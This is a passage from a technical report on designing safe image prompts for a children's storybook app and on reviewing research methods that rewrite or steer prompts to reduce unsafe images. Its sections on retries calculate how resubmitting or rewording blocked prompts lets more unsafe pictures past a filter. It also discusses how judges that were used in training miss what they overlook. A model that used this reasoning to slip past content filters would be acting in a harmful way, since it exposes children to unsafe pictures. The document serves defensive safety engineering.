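The rules should also require the module to choose a moment that looks harmless to someone who hasn't heard the story. For example, on the page where Pip wakes on a country lane and escapes from a car, the module should choose Pip in the hedge with the lane empty behind him rather than Pip asleep in front of the headlights.

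### Only what a picture can show

Thoughts, sounds and explanations should stay out of the form because the generator can only guess how to draw them. Xu and colleagues remove sounds and thoughts, and *Plot'n Polish* (2025), another story-illustration system, also leaves out dialogue and the reasons for characters' actions. A program can search for words like "knew", "remembered" and "heard", and a second language model can check whether a photograph could show each remaining phrase. Xu and colleagues' pipeline lets a prompt through even if it still fails after the last review, but a children's application should reject it.

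Applying this rule mechanically can make a picture worse. On the page where Pip is covered in jam, the explanation for the red splashes makes the scene funny. The module should turn the explanation into something visible, such as an open jam jar in Pip's paws, and put it near the start of the prompt.

### Age, clothing and setting for people

Image generators have sometimes produced sexualised pictures when the prompt did not describe the people in the scene, as the early version of DALL·E 3 did for a picnic in the park. The form can therefore require an age, everyday clothing and a setting for every person. "A girl of about six in a yellow raincoat and boots, in a school playground" leaves the generator much less to fill in than "a girl in the rain".

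Each person needs their own entries. When OpenAI described a guitarist as Asian and left the violinist beside him undescribed, the violinist tended to look Asian too. The program should ask for these details only when a character's category is "person", which would have kept them out of the descriptions of the potato kings.

The rule is sensible, but there is little evidence that it prevents sexualised pictures. OpenAI scored the added descriptions of people, but the score measured whether prompts described people in the varied way that OpenAI wanted, not whether they contained sexual content. A second rewriting model raised the score from 64.0 to 77.1, though OpenAI launched without it, partly because it would have made users wait longer.

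ViMax has stricter rules. The instructions for writing its 35 test stories require every character to be at least 20 years old and modestly dressed, and they prohibit violence, disturbing imagery, celebrities and copyrighted characters. Huang and colleagues say that these constraints reduce risks within the test set, but they didn't compare stories written with and without them. The rules don't seem to apply to the rest of the system, since one of its showcase videos follows a character from childhood to adulthood.

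A picture book about a new school can't use the adults-only rule. Photographs of real children need particular care. *AutiHero* (2025), a system that makes illustrated stories for autistic children, converts parents' photographs into stylised portraits to remove identifiable facial details.

### Contradictions, length and repetition

Fixed fields prevent some contradictions, because a field for the time of day can hold "day" or "night" but not both. A short list of incompatible values can catch others, such as rain in a cloudless sky. Physical impossibilities, such as a hedgehog that is rolled into a ball and waving with both arms, need a reviewer that understands the scene, because no simple list would include them.

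Shi and colleagues use a language model to check each prompt before any drawing starts. It checks whether the positions of people and objects make sense, whether the action is physically possible and whether objects match those in neighbouring clips. If it finds problems, it lists them, explains the cause and suggests a correction, and the system rewrites the prompt. When Shi and colleagues removed all their reviews, including those of scripts, pictures and videos, the score for consistent character positions fell from 3.52 to 3.04 out of 5. Because all the reviews were removed together, the test can't show how much the prompt review helped.

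Some prompts, such as a wolf tucking a lamb into bed, make sense as text but contradict what the generator has learned. Text checks are unlikely to catch these contradictions, so the application has to examine the picture.

The program should count tokens with the same tokenizer as the generator's text encoder and keep prompts somewhat below the encoder's limit. For an encoder that reads 77 tokens, a cap of 60 would be reasonable. If a prompt is too long, the program should remove a whole optional field, such as the weather, rather than cut a sentence in the middle. Newer encoders need a cap as well, because extra wording can make pictures worse long before the prompt reaches the encoder's limit.

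Repetition is easy to measure. The program can list every sequence of three consecutive words in a prompt and calculate

repeated-phrase score = sequences that have already appeared / all sequences

A score of 0 means no three-word sequence occurs twice. A cap of about 10% allows harmless repeats, such as "in a blue" appearing once for a scarf and once for a bed. The figure is a guess, and each developer should adjust it using stored prompts.

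### Missing pictures and a fallback

If a prompt mentions "the same bedroom as on page one", the generator needs the picture of that bedroom. AutiHero matches each page to the people and places in it, then sends their descriptions and pictures along with the scene. ViMax works out which shots each shot depends on and draws those first. When Huang and colleagues removed all these links between shots, their consistency score fell by 8.7%.

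A program can enforce this with a field that lists the pictures a page needs. It rejects the prompt if a listed file is missing or if the text mentions another page. It should attach only pictures that have passed every check, because a bad picture on page one could otherwise affect the next five pages.

Finally, every page needs a fallback picture for when everything else fails. Without one, the application has to leave a gap or keep trying. A person should choose the picture before the application is released, because generating it on demand could fail too. For the hedgehog book, it could be a blue scarf on a hook, which would suit almost any page.

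### Which rules have evidence of a safety effect

| System | Rules or steps | What the makers measured | Evidence of a safety effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | Rewriting, refusals, name lists, output check | Pictures of public figures | Yes, for all the steps together |
| MM-StoryAgent (Xu and colleagues) | Visible things only, fixed descriptions, a reviewer | Match between picture and text | None |
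| ViMax (Huang and colleagues) | Adults only, modest clothing, no violence | No test of these rules | Asserted only |
| ViMax (Huang and colleagues) | Choosing the better of two pictures | Consistency between shots | None |
| One Sentence, One Drama (Shi and colleagues) | Review of prompts, pictures and clips | Story, continuity and sound | None |

The argument for most of these rules is therefore based on how generators fail, and a developer who adopts them should compare pictures made with and without the rules for the same story pages.

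For each shot, ViMax makes two versions of the key picture, and a vision-language model picks the better one. This step could easily be mistaken for a safety measure. Removing it lowered the consistency score by 3.8%, from 0.557 to about 0.536. Making more versions also lowered the score, to 0.504 with three and 0.519 with four, both below the score with no selection. Huang and colleagues suggest that extra plausible candidates make the selection noisier, though with only 35 stories some of the difference may be chance.

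The judge compares the characters, the layout and the match with the description, and has no instruction about safety. In one example, it marked a picture down because a dog described as crouching was standing. If one of two fox pictures showed bared teeth and matched the prompt slightly better, the judge would presumably choose that one. A storybook application should first discard pictures unfit for the child, then compare the rest.

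### One page before and after

Suppose a page of the hedgehog book reads: "Pip hid under the bed until the thunder stopped. Then Pip waved at the moon from the window, and Pip knew he had been brave all along." A module with no rules except an instruction to keep the pictures cheerful might write:

> a small brown hedgehog in a blue scarf hiding under the bed, then a small brown hedgehog in a blue scarf waving at the window, a small brown hedgehog in a blue scarf knowing he was brave all along, sunny night, the same bedroom as on page one

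This describes two moments and a thought, sets the scene on a sunny night and refers to a picture that the generator doesn't have. It also mentions the hedgehog three times, so the generator may draw three hedgehogs. A module that fills in fields could write this instead:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Character | a small brown hedgehog in a blue scarf |
| Action | standing on a stool and waving at the window |
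| Place | a bedroom with a lit lamp |
| Time and weather | night, a full moon and a clear sky |
| Style | children's book watercolour |

The program then joins the entries:

> a small brown hedgehog in a blue scarf, standing on a stool and waving at the window, a bedroom with a lit lamp, night, a full moon and a clear sky, children's book watercolour

The first prompt has 48 words and therefore 46 three-word sequences. Pip's description contains six of them, and the second and third copies repeat all six, so there are 12 repeats and the score is 12 / 46, or 26%. The new prompt has 34 words and 32 sequences, none of which repeats, so its score is 0%. The prompt for the jam page, with seven copies of the description, would score 65%.

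The score can only catch exact copying. Replacing "sunny night" with "clear night" wouldn't change it, and a module that wrote "little brown hedgehog", "tiny brown hedgehog" and "small hedgehog" would score well while making the same mistake.

### From story page to finished picture

The rules fit together in a short procedure:

1. The module chooses one moment on the page and fills in the fields.
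2. The program checks the fields, the length, the repeated-phrase score and any attached pictures. If something is wrong, it sends the errors back to the module, at most twice.
3. If the form is valid, the program joins the fields and requests one picture.
4. If the service returns a picture, a vision-language judge checks whether it fits the page and whether it could frighten a four-year-old who hasn't heard the story.
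5. If any of these steps fails, the module chooses a different scene and the program repeats steps 1 to 4 once.
6. If the new scene also fails, the application shows the fallback picture and saves the page for a person to review.

The module can safely correct a prompt's form more than once because the checks in step 2 cover how the prompt is written, and no picture exists yet. Repeated corrections would stop being safe if the developer added a safety classifier to step 2 and let the module rewrite the same scene until the classifier accepted it.

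### What happens when a program keeps trying

When a service blocks a harmless picture, it is natural to try again. In the forum post *Image Generation Mistakenly Flags 90% of all images as "Inappropriate"*, a developer whose application queued its own image prompts complained that the system had blocked pictures of burgers, fries and a map. Retries are also getting quicker. OpenAI says Images 2.6 generates pictures 50% faster than before.

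Resubmitting a blocked prompt is risky when the scene really is inappropriate. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5 with the Sunburst model, the service blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and showed an unsafe picture for 0.52%. An application that accepts the first answer therefore has a 0.52% chance of showing something unsafe, and the chance is higher if it resubmits the prompt after every block.

Let b be the chance of a block and u the chance that the service shows an unsafe picture. The first attempt shows one with probability u. For the second attempt to do so, the first must have been blocked, so that probability is bu. For the third it is b²u, and so on. The total after n attempts is

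u(1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹) = u(1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b)

As n grows, bⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches

u / (1 − b) = 0.0052 / (1 − 0.891) ≈ 4.8%

| Most attempts allowed | Chance of getting any picture | Chance of showing an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.52% |
| 2 | 21% | 0.98% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 68% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 90% | 4.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 4.8% |

About one in 21 of the pictures shown is unsafe in every row, regardless of the number of attempts. Retrying replaces some blocks with pictures, including some that the filter should have stopped. Asking for several pictures at once has the same effect. An application that requests two and shows one of those that pass also has a 0.98% chance of showing an unsafe picture.

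The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same chances, but real prompts differ. If the service always blocks certain prompts, retrying them will never produce unsafe pictures, and the total could stay near 0.52%. But if a prompt describes a scene that nobody could draw safely, every picture that gets through will be unsafe. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 4.8%. The 4.8% estimate also depends on what appears to be a single unsafe picture among the 21 shown, so even for this set of prompts the true share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 24%.

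Retries have a much smaller effect in ordinary use. In the earlier example of everyday traffic, with a filter that has 95% recall, the service blocked 1.94% of requests and showed inappropriate pictures for 0.05%. Under the same assumptions, unlimited retries would raise the share of requests that show inappropriate pictures only to 0.051%. Most storybook pages are never blocked, so retries hardly affect the average. The risk is concentrated in the few pages that are blocked repeatedly, which are also the most likely to have something wrong with them.

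Rewording a blocked prompt can be more dangerous than resubmitting it, because a module that keeps describing the same frightening scene in new words will end up with a description that the filter doesn't recognise. If the developer then saves successful prompts as examples for the module, the module will learn to write more like them, even though nobody intended to get around the filter.

When DALL·E 3 produced a suggestive picture, OpenAI's system retried with a generation process changed to steer away from such content. A developer who uses a generation service usually can't change that process, but can change what the picture shows.

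Two attempts per page is a reasonable limit, with a different scene for the second. If the first picture was Pip beneath a window full of lightning, the second could be two mugs of cocoa on a kitchen table. The program can enforce the change by requiring a new action and a new place. If the new scene has only the 0.05% risk of ordinary traffic, the total risk for a page that began with one of OpenAI's sexual prompts would be about 0.56%, compared with 0.98% for trying the same prompt twice. Technical faults, such as a lost connection, needn't count toward the limit, because no check has rejected anything.

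### Dull pictures and missing people

All these rules could make the book bland. Shi and colleagues saw a similar problem in their scripts, which became "safer but flatter" with each round of revision because the reviewers kept deleting surprises and reversals. Their system now records everything the reviewers remove or weaken, along with the reason. After the last round, it restores whatever it can without damaging the story's logic or making a scene impossible to film.

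The storybook application could do the same with pictures. If a reviewer removes the lightning from all six pages, the program can report that a story about thunder no longer has a storm, and the module can put back one distant flash behind the hills. The restored version would have to go through every check again.

The wording of the rules matters as well. *SPOT* (2026) describes a prompt rewriter whose instructions require a bright, cheerful scene suitable for very young children, even at the expense of the original atmosphere. Under that rule, Pip would have nothing to be afraid of. But two of the rewriter's other instructions are worth copying. It must change only the words that carry an unsafe or dark mood, and it must leave a prompt alone if it is already safe and cheerful.

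The rules for children's stories in *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) are a better model for the storm. They allow conflict if it is playful or gently symbolic and has no blood or gore, and they allow affection between friends and family. The rules were written for text but can be applied to pictures fairly easily. A storm may be loud and dark as long as Pip is indoors, unhurt and not alone.

Losing legitimate subjects is a bigger problem than dullness. A rule that every character must be an adult removes children, and a fixed list of permitted clothes could easily leave out a headscarf or a hospital gown. Changing the scene after every block could also remove ordinary subjects that services tend to refuse, such as breastfeeding. The required fields should therefore accept any age, body, religion or family that the story mentions. The module should take these details from the story and not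 change them on the second attempt.

The developer can also record what each replaced page was meant to show. If 2% of all pages end up with the fallback picture but 20% of pages with a wheelchair do, something is wrong with the rules or the service. If the service keeps refusing a subject, the publisher can pay an illustrator to draw a few pictures of it.

Parents can also check the prompts. Plot'n Polish lets users review and correct the prompts and the plot before any drawing begins. The storybook application could show the parent six short scene descriptions, which would take less than a minute to read. A parent would probably notice that the bedroom was sunny at night, and could ask for the storm to be put back.

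## Rewriting prompts for safety, and what it achieves in tests

There is little evidence that hand-written rules for prompts make pictures safer, but researchers have measured the effects of automatic rewriting. In their tests, software changes a risky prompt, or the numbers that the text encoder makes from it, and a classifier counts the pictures that are still unsafe. The four methods below cut the number of unsafe pictures by roughly three-quarters or more. But most of the test prompts came from I2P, the 2022 collection of prompts behind inappropriate pictures, and they are far riskier than anything in the hedgehog book.

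### Rewriting the prompts that look risky

Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, describe a system called VALOR, which they published at the 2026 AAAI conference. It handles each prompt in six steps:

1. A word list catches prompts that contain forbidden terms.
2. A second test turns the prompt into a list of numbers and flags it if it is too close to any of a set of unsafe phrases.
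3. A third test flags the prompt if it is close to both a sensitive place, such as a parliament, and an act that doesn't belong there.
4. A grammar test looks for prompts that name something unsafe in order to forbid it.
5. If any test flags the prompt, a language model rewrites it, with instructions that depend on the kind of problem. Other prompts go to the generator unchanged.
6. A checker examines the picture. If the picture fails, VALOR adds a request for a safe, respectful illustration to the prompt and draws again.

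The grammar test exists because generators handle negation badly and may draw what a prompt rules out. Given a comforting storybook sentence like "There was no monster under the bed," a generator may draw the monster. A better prompt would describe what is there, such as a pair of slippers on a bare floor.

Zhao and colleagues tested VALOR with four small language models and four open generators. On sexual prompts from I2P, with a DeepSeek model rewriting the prompts, the share of safe pictures rose from 67.9% to 92.7% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 72.2% to 98.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The language models added between 0.6 and 2.5 seconds per prompt. On ordinary photo captions, pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 matched their prompts as well with VALOR as without it. Zhao and colleagues report that VALOR had the best safety scores, but on the I2P prompts a rival called RECE was slightly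 ahead, at 92.9% to VALOR's 92.7%.

Zhao and colleagues removed each text test in turn to see what it contributed. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and their own set of 412 prompts, many of which describe behaviour that clashes with its setting.

| Version | Harmless prompts flagged | Risky prompts missed | Safe pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0% | 100% | 91.5% |
| Full VALOR | 6.5% | 11.2% | 96.8% |
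| Without the word list | 7.2% | 13.5% | 96.8% |
| Without the unsafe phrases | 4.6% | 16.6% | 97.1% |
| Without the place-and-act test | 8.5% | 12.7% | 96.1% |
| Rewrite every prompt | 100% | 0% | 97.3% |

Rewriting every prompt was as safe as using the full system, so the checks before the rewriter add no measurable safety. They are useful because they leave most harmless prompts unchanged. The order of the middle rows means little, because a difference of half a point in the last column is about two pictures, and the unmodified generator scored 84.9% on the same task in the main results.

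Every version in the table includes the picture check, so its contribution is unknown. The published procedure also ends after the second drawing without checking it. A storybook application that copied this design would need to add that check.

### Showing the picture to the rewriter

A check that reads only the prompt can't detect content that appears only in the picture. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) therefore generate the picture first. A vision-language model receives the user's original prompt and the latest picture, and either keeps the picture or writes a new prompt. The generator makes a new picture from that prompt, and the process repeats for up to three rounds.

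To create training examples, GPT-4.1 went through 3,390 I2P prompts, each with a picture from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and made the same choice. Its instructions included sample rewrites, one of which replaced a gun on a table beside a cat with a toy water gun. A much smaller model, with about 3 billion parameters, learned to imitate these decisions. It then practised on 842 prompts and received a reward for each picture:

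R = [1 − Q(i)] + β C(p₀, i)

Here Q(i) is the score that the classifier Q16 gives picture i for being inappropriate, C(p₀, i) is the CLIP match between the picture and the original prompt p₀, and β sets how much the match counts. The reward for a rewrite was the improvement in R from the old picture to the new one, and the reward for keeping the old picture was a fixed bonus. The model should therefore learn to rewrite only when the expected improvement is larger than the bonus. With a bonus of 0.3, about 17% of pictures were unsafe after one round, but with 0.5 the model left too many prompts unchanged and the rate was 32%.

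The main test used 300 I2P prompts, 50 from each of six categories, with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Jeon and colleagues compared their method with POSI, an earlier method in which a language model rewrites the prompt without using a picture. They counted a picture as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. Because Q16 had also supplied the training reward, they graded the pictures again with a classifier not used in training.

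| | Unsafe according to Q16 or NudeNet | Unsafe according to the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 49% | 25% |
| POSI, text only | 24% | 13% |
| With the picture, one round | 18% | 14% |
| With the picture, three rounds | 13% | 11% |

The first column suggests that using the picture in rewriting helps a great deal. In the second column, one round with the picture is no better than text alone, and three rounds are only slightly better. The picture did help on a separate set of prompts built from fixed templates, where the second classifier flagged 26% of pictures with POSI and 20% after either one or three rounds with the picture. Rewriting clearly works on prompts like these, but the evidence that seeing the picture helps further is much weaker than the headline figures imply.

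More rounds also made the pictures fit the original prompt less well. The new method's score for fit fell from 0.233 after one round to 0.212 after three, compared with 0.230 for POSI.

One aim of the method was to leave good pictures alone, but the small model did this badly. It kept only 8% of the first pictures, although 51% of them passed both Q16 and NudeNet. So it rewrote at least 43% of the prompts when neither classifier detected a problem in the picture. A model with 7 billion parameters kept 37% of the first pictures and was nearly as safe after one round, at 19%.

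If the model rewrites the prompt in the last allowed round, the user also gets the resulting picture unchecked. Even with three rounds, this happened for 85% of prompts with the small model and 11% with the larger one. A children's application should show the fallback picture in these cases, or at least run one more check.

Each round calls the vision-language model once and generates another picture unless the model accepts the current one. Three rounds can therefore require four pictures for a single page.

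### Why the picture matters for accidents

A vision-language model that examines the generated image can catch harm amplification. If the storm prompt produces a wounded hedgehog, the model may detect the wound and specify an unhurt hedgehog in the next prompt, whereas a text-only rewriter would find nothing to change.

But the rewritten prompt also starts from new noise, and a second picture from the original prompt might have been safe too. If attempts were independent and a perfect check discarded every unsafe picture, retrying each failed prompt once, unchanged, would cut a rate of 49% to 24% (0.49 × 0.49), the same as POSI achieved. The real figure would be higher because some prompts fail nearly every time. Jeon and colleagues compared their method with other safety methods but not with a simple retry, so it is unclear how much of their improvement came from the new wording.

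Drawing the storybook picture a second time would probably remove a wound that appears once in a thousand attempts, but it probably wouldn't fix a scene that looks like an accident every time, such as the hedgehog on the country lane.

### Changing the numbers instead of the words

Two other methods leave the prompt's wording alone and change the numbers that steer the generator. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of them, PromptSan, which has two versions. ("NSFW" stands for "not safe for work".)

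In the first method, a classifier scores the text encoder's output. If the score is too high, the software calculates how strongly each token affects it and selects the most influential tenth or so. It then adjusts the numbers representing those tokens in ten small steps to move the score towards a safe level. Changing only these tokens worked better than changing all of them.

The second version adds a suffix of 20 tokens that don't correspond to real words. During training, the generator generates images from harmful prompts with the suffix attached. An image classifier identifies which tokens matter most, and a text classifier adjusts them. After training, the software adds the suffix only to prompts that the text classifier flags. Reusing the same suffix is much faster than working out new changes for each prompt.

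Xie and colleagues tested both versions with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on all 4,703 I2P prompts. NudeNet found 659 exposed body parts in the pictures from the unmodified generator, 43 with the first version and 38 with the suffix. The best of five rival methods left 77. These counts don't show what share of the pictures were unsafe, because one picture may contain several body parts. Of the original 659, 295 were armpits, bellies and feet, which many services would allow.

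On ordinary captions, PromptSan's pictures matched their text about as well as rival methods' did. Combining its two versions gave worse results. Changing the tokens before adding the suffix left 47 body parts. The reverse order left 201, perhaps because the suffix interfered with the classifier that selects which tokens to change. Developers who combine protections should test them together as well as separately.

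Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, place learned numbers in front of the prompt. GPT-4o first rewrote harmful prompts into safe ones with a similar meaning. After discarding rewrites that had drifted too far or still gave unsafe pictures, the researchers had 572 pairs. They then trained the added numbers so that a harmful prompt would steer the generator like its safe partner. If ε_u is the network's noise prediction for the unsafe prompt, ε_s for the safe one, and ε_v for the unsafe prompt with the added numbers, training reduces

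max(0, ‖ε_v − ε_s‖² − ‖ε_v − ε_u‖² + M)

This term becomes zero once ε_v is closer to the safe prediction than to the unsafe one by the margin M. A second term keeps the added numbers from changing what safe prompts produce. The two terms need careful balancing. In one set of tests, a heavier weight on safety cut the share of unsafe sexual pictures from 66.5% to 1.0%, but the score for how well pictures matched ordinary prompts fell from 26.3 to 20.3.

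PromptSafe has a gate to avoid spoiling harmless pictures. The gate is a small classifier that estimates how harmful a prompt is on a scale from 0 to 1. The software multiplies the added numbers by this estimate, so they have full strength for a clearly harmful prompt and almost none for a harmless one.

PromptSafe reduced the average share of unsafe pictures from 38.19% to 2.36% in tests of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four categories of harmful prompts. The share was 6.22% with PromptGuard, 8.33% with SafeGuider and 11.07% with UCE. These percentages are consistent with a test of 804 pictures, of which 19 were unsafe with PromptSafe and 50 with PromptGuard, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Pictures matched ordinary captions almost as well as before (26.30 against 26.56), and each still took 0.58 seconds to generate. The protection was weaker when Jing and colleagues moved the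 trained numbers to generators with a different text encoder.

The gate makes PromptSafe a poor defence against harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful images. Ordinary captions scored 0.07 on average, which leaves the added numbers at 7% of their strength. A prompt like "Person venting frustration", which once produced a splatter of blood, would probably also score low, so the protection would be almost off.

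### Steering the generator or editing the picture

Other methods intervene while the picture is being generated. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, leave the generator unchanged and train a small network to steer it. Every five steps out of 50, the network estimates how unsafe the finished picture will be and sets how strongly to push the generator away from unsafe content. On 647 I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 41% to 21%, the same as with SAFREE, an existing method that needs no training. Checking at every step lowered the share to 17% but raised the time per picture from 2.05 to 4.35 seconds. Because the method responds to the picture as well as the prompt, it could in principle catch unsafe content that appears by accident before the picture is finished.

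*SafeEditor* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) edits the finished picture instead. Its model generates a text description of what is wrong, redraws the picture with a small change, and repeats this until it detects nothing more to fix. On harmful prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, this raised the share of safe pictures from 85.3% to 94.4%. PromptGuard reached 96.9%, but it lowered the score for how well the picture matches the prompt from 33.6 to 25.1, while SafeEditor lowered it only to 32.6. PromptGuard had seemed to lower this score only slightly in the PromptSafe tests, because those measured it only on harmless captions. For the storybook, editing could remove a wound and keep the rest of the page, including a hedgehog that looks the same as on page one.

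### Who grades the results

These results can't be combined into a ranking because the tests differ too much. Without protection, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced unsafe pictures at rates of 49%, 38%, 32% and 15% in four of the papers, depending on the prompts and the judge.

In several cases, the judge had also helped to build the method:

| Method | Main judge | The judge's part in training |
|---|---|---|
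| Iterative Prompt Refinement | Q16 and NudeNet | Q16 supplied the reward |
| PromptSafe | A multi-category image checker | The same checker selected the training pairs |
| PromptSan | NudeNet | None |
| SafeEditor | GPT-4o | GPT-4o labelled the training pictures |
| Han and Lee's method | NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation tool | Both supplied the reward |

A model rewarded by a classifier learns to avoid whatever that classifier flags. Training does not discourage harmful pictures that the classifier misses, and a test that uses the same classifier will miss them too. Testing with a second judge partly solves this problem. Han and Lee repeated their test with Q16, which they had not used in training, and their method still did well (20% unsafe, against 23% for SAFREE). Iterative Prompt Refinement lost most of its lead over POSI under a second judge. None of the unsafe rates given here came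 from human raters, and no judge was set up to assess whether pictures suited a four-year-old, so a picture of the toothy fox would probably have counted as a success.

### From test prompts to ordinary requests

Harmful prompts let researchers run much smaller tests. If half of the pictures are unsafe, about 60 prompts per version give a good chance of detecting a method that halves the rate. Harmless prompts produce unsafe pictures far less often. When Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5 to generate pictures from 5,500 harmless prompts for their training data, GPT-4o rejected 35 of the pictures (0.64%), some perhaps by mistake. A test would need about 7,300 pictures per version to detect a halving of that rate equally reliably.

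But a method that greatly reduces unsafe pictures from harmful prompts can have a much smaller effect on the total in ordinary use. Suppose that 1% of a million requests resemble the I2P prompts and 49% of those produce unsafe pictures, as do 0.64% of the other requests. That makes 4,900 unsafe pictures from harmful prompts and about 6,300 from harmless ones. A text-only method that halves the first number and leaves the second unchanged would reduce the total by only 22%. It would have almost no effect in the storybook application, where nearly every prompt is harmless.

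The generators in these measurements also ran without a commercial service's filters, which would already have stopped many of the pictures. Suppose a filter catches 80 of 100 unsafe pictures and a rewriter prevents 50 of the 100. If the filter would have caught all 50, users get fewer refusals but still see 20 unsafe pictures. If the rewriter prevents half of the pictures the filter would catch and half of those it would miss, users see 10. None of the six papers reports which case is closer to the truth.

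A developer who uses a hosted service also can't apply PromptSan, PromptSafe or Han and Lee's method, because they need access to the generator's internals. VALOR, Iterative Prompt Refinement and SafeEditor work from outside, but they would receive only pictures that had passed the service's filter. The harmful ones among these matter most, but they may be the hardest to recognise.

None of the six papers measured how a commercial service handles harmless but repetitive or incoherent prompts. Jeon and colleagues show some example pictures from DALL·E 3 but no failure rates for it, and the prompts were deliberate attempts to get around safety measures. A prompt that describes the hedgehog seven times isn't close to any unsafe phrase, so VALOR's text tests would probably pass it unchanged, and PromptSafe's gate would probably stay nearly closed. A developer could test such prompts by running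 a stored set in three ways: as written, with a second image generated whenever a check rejects the first, and with the prompt rewritten before that second attempt. If people labelled the results without knowing which version produced them, the difference between the last two would show what rewriting adds.
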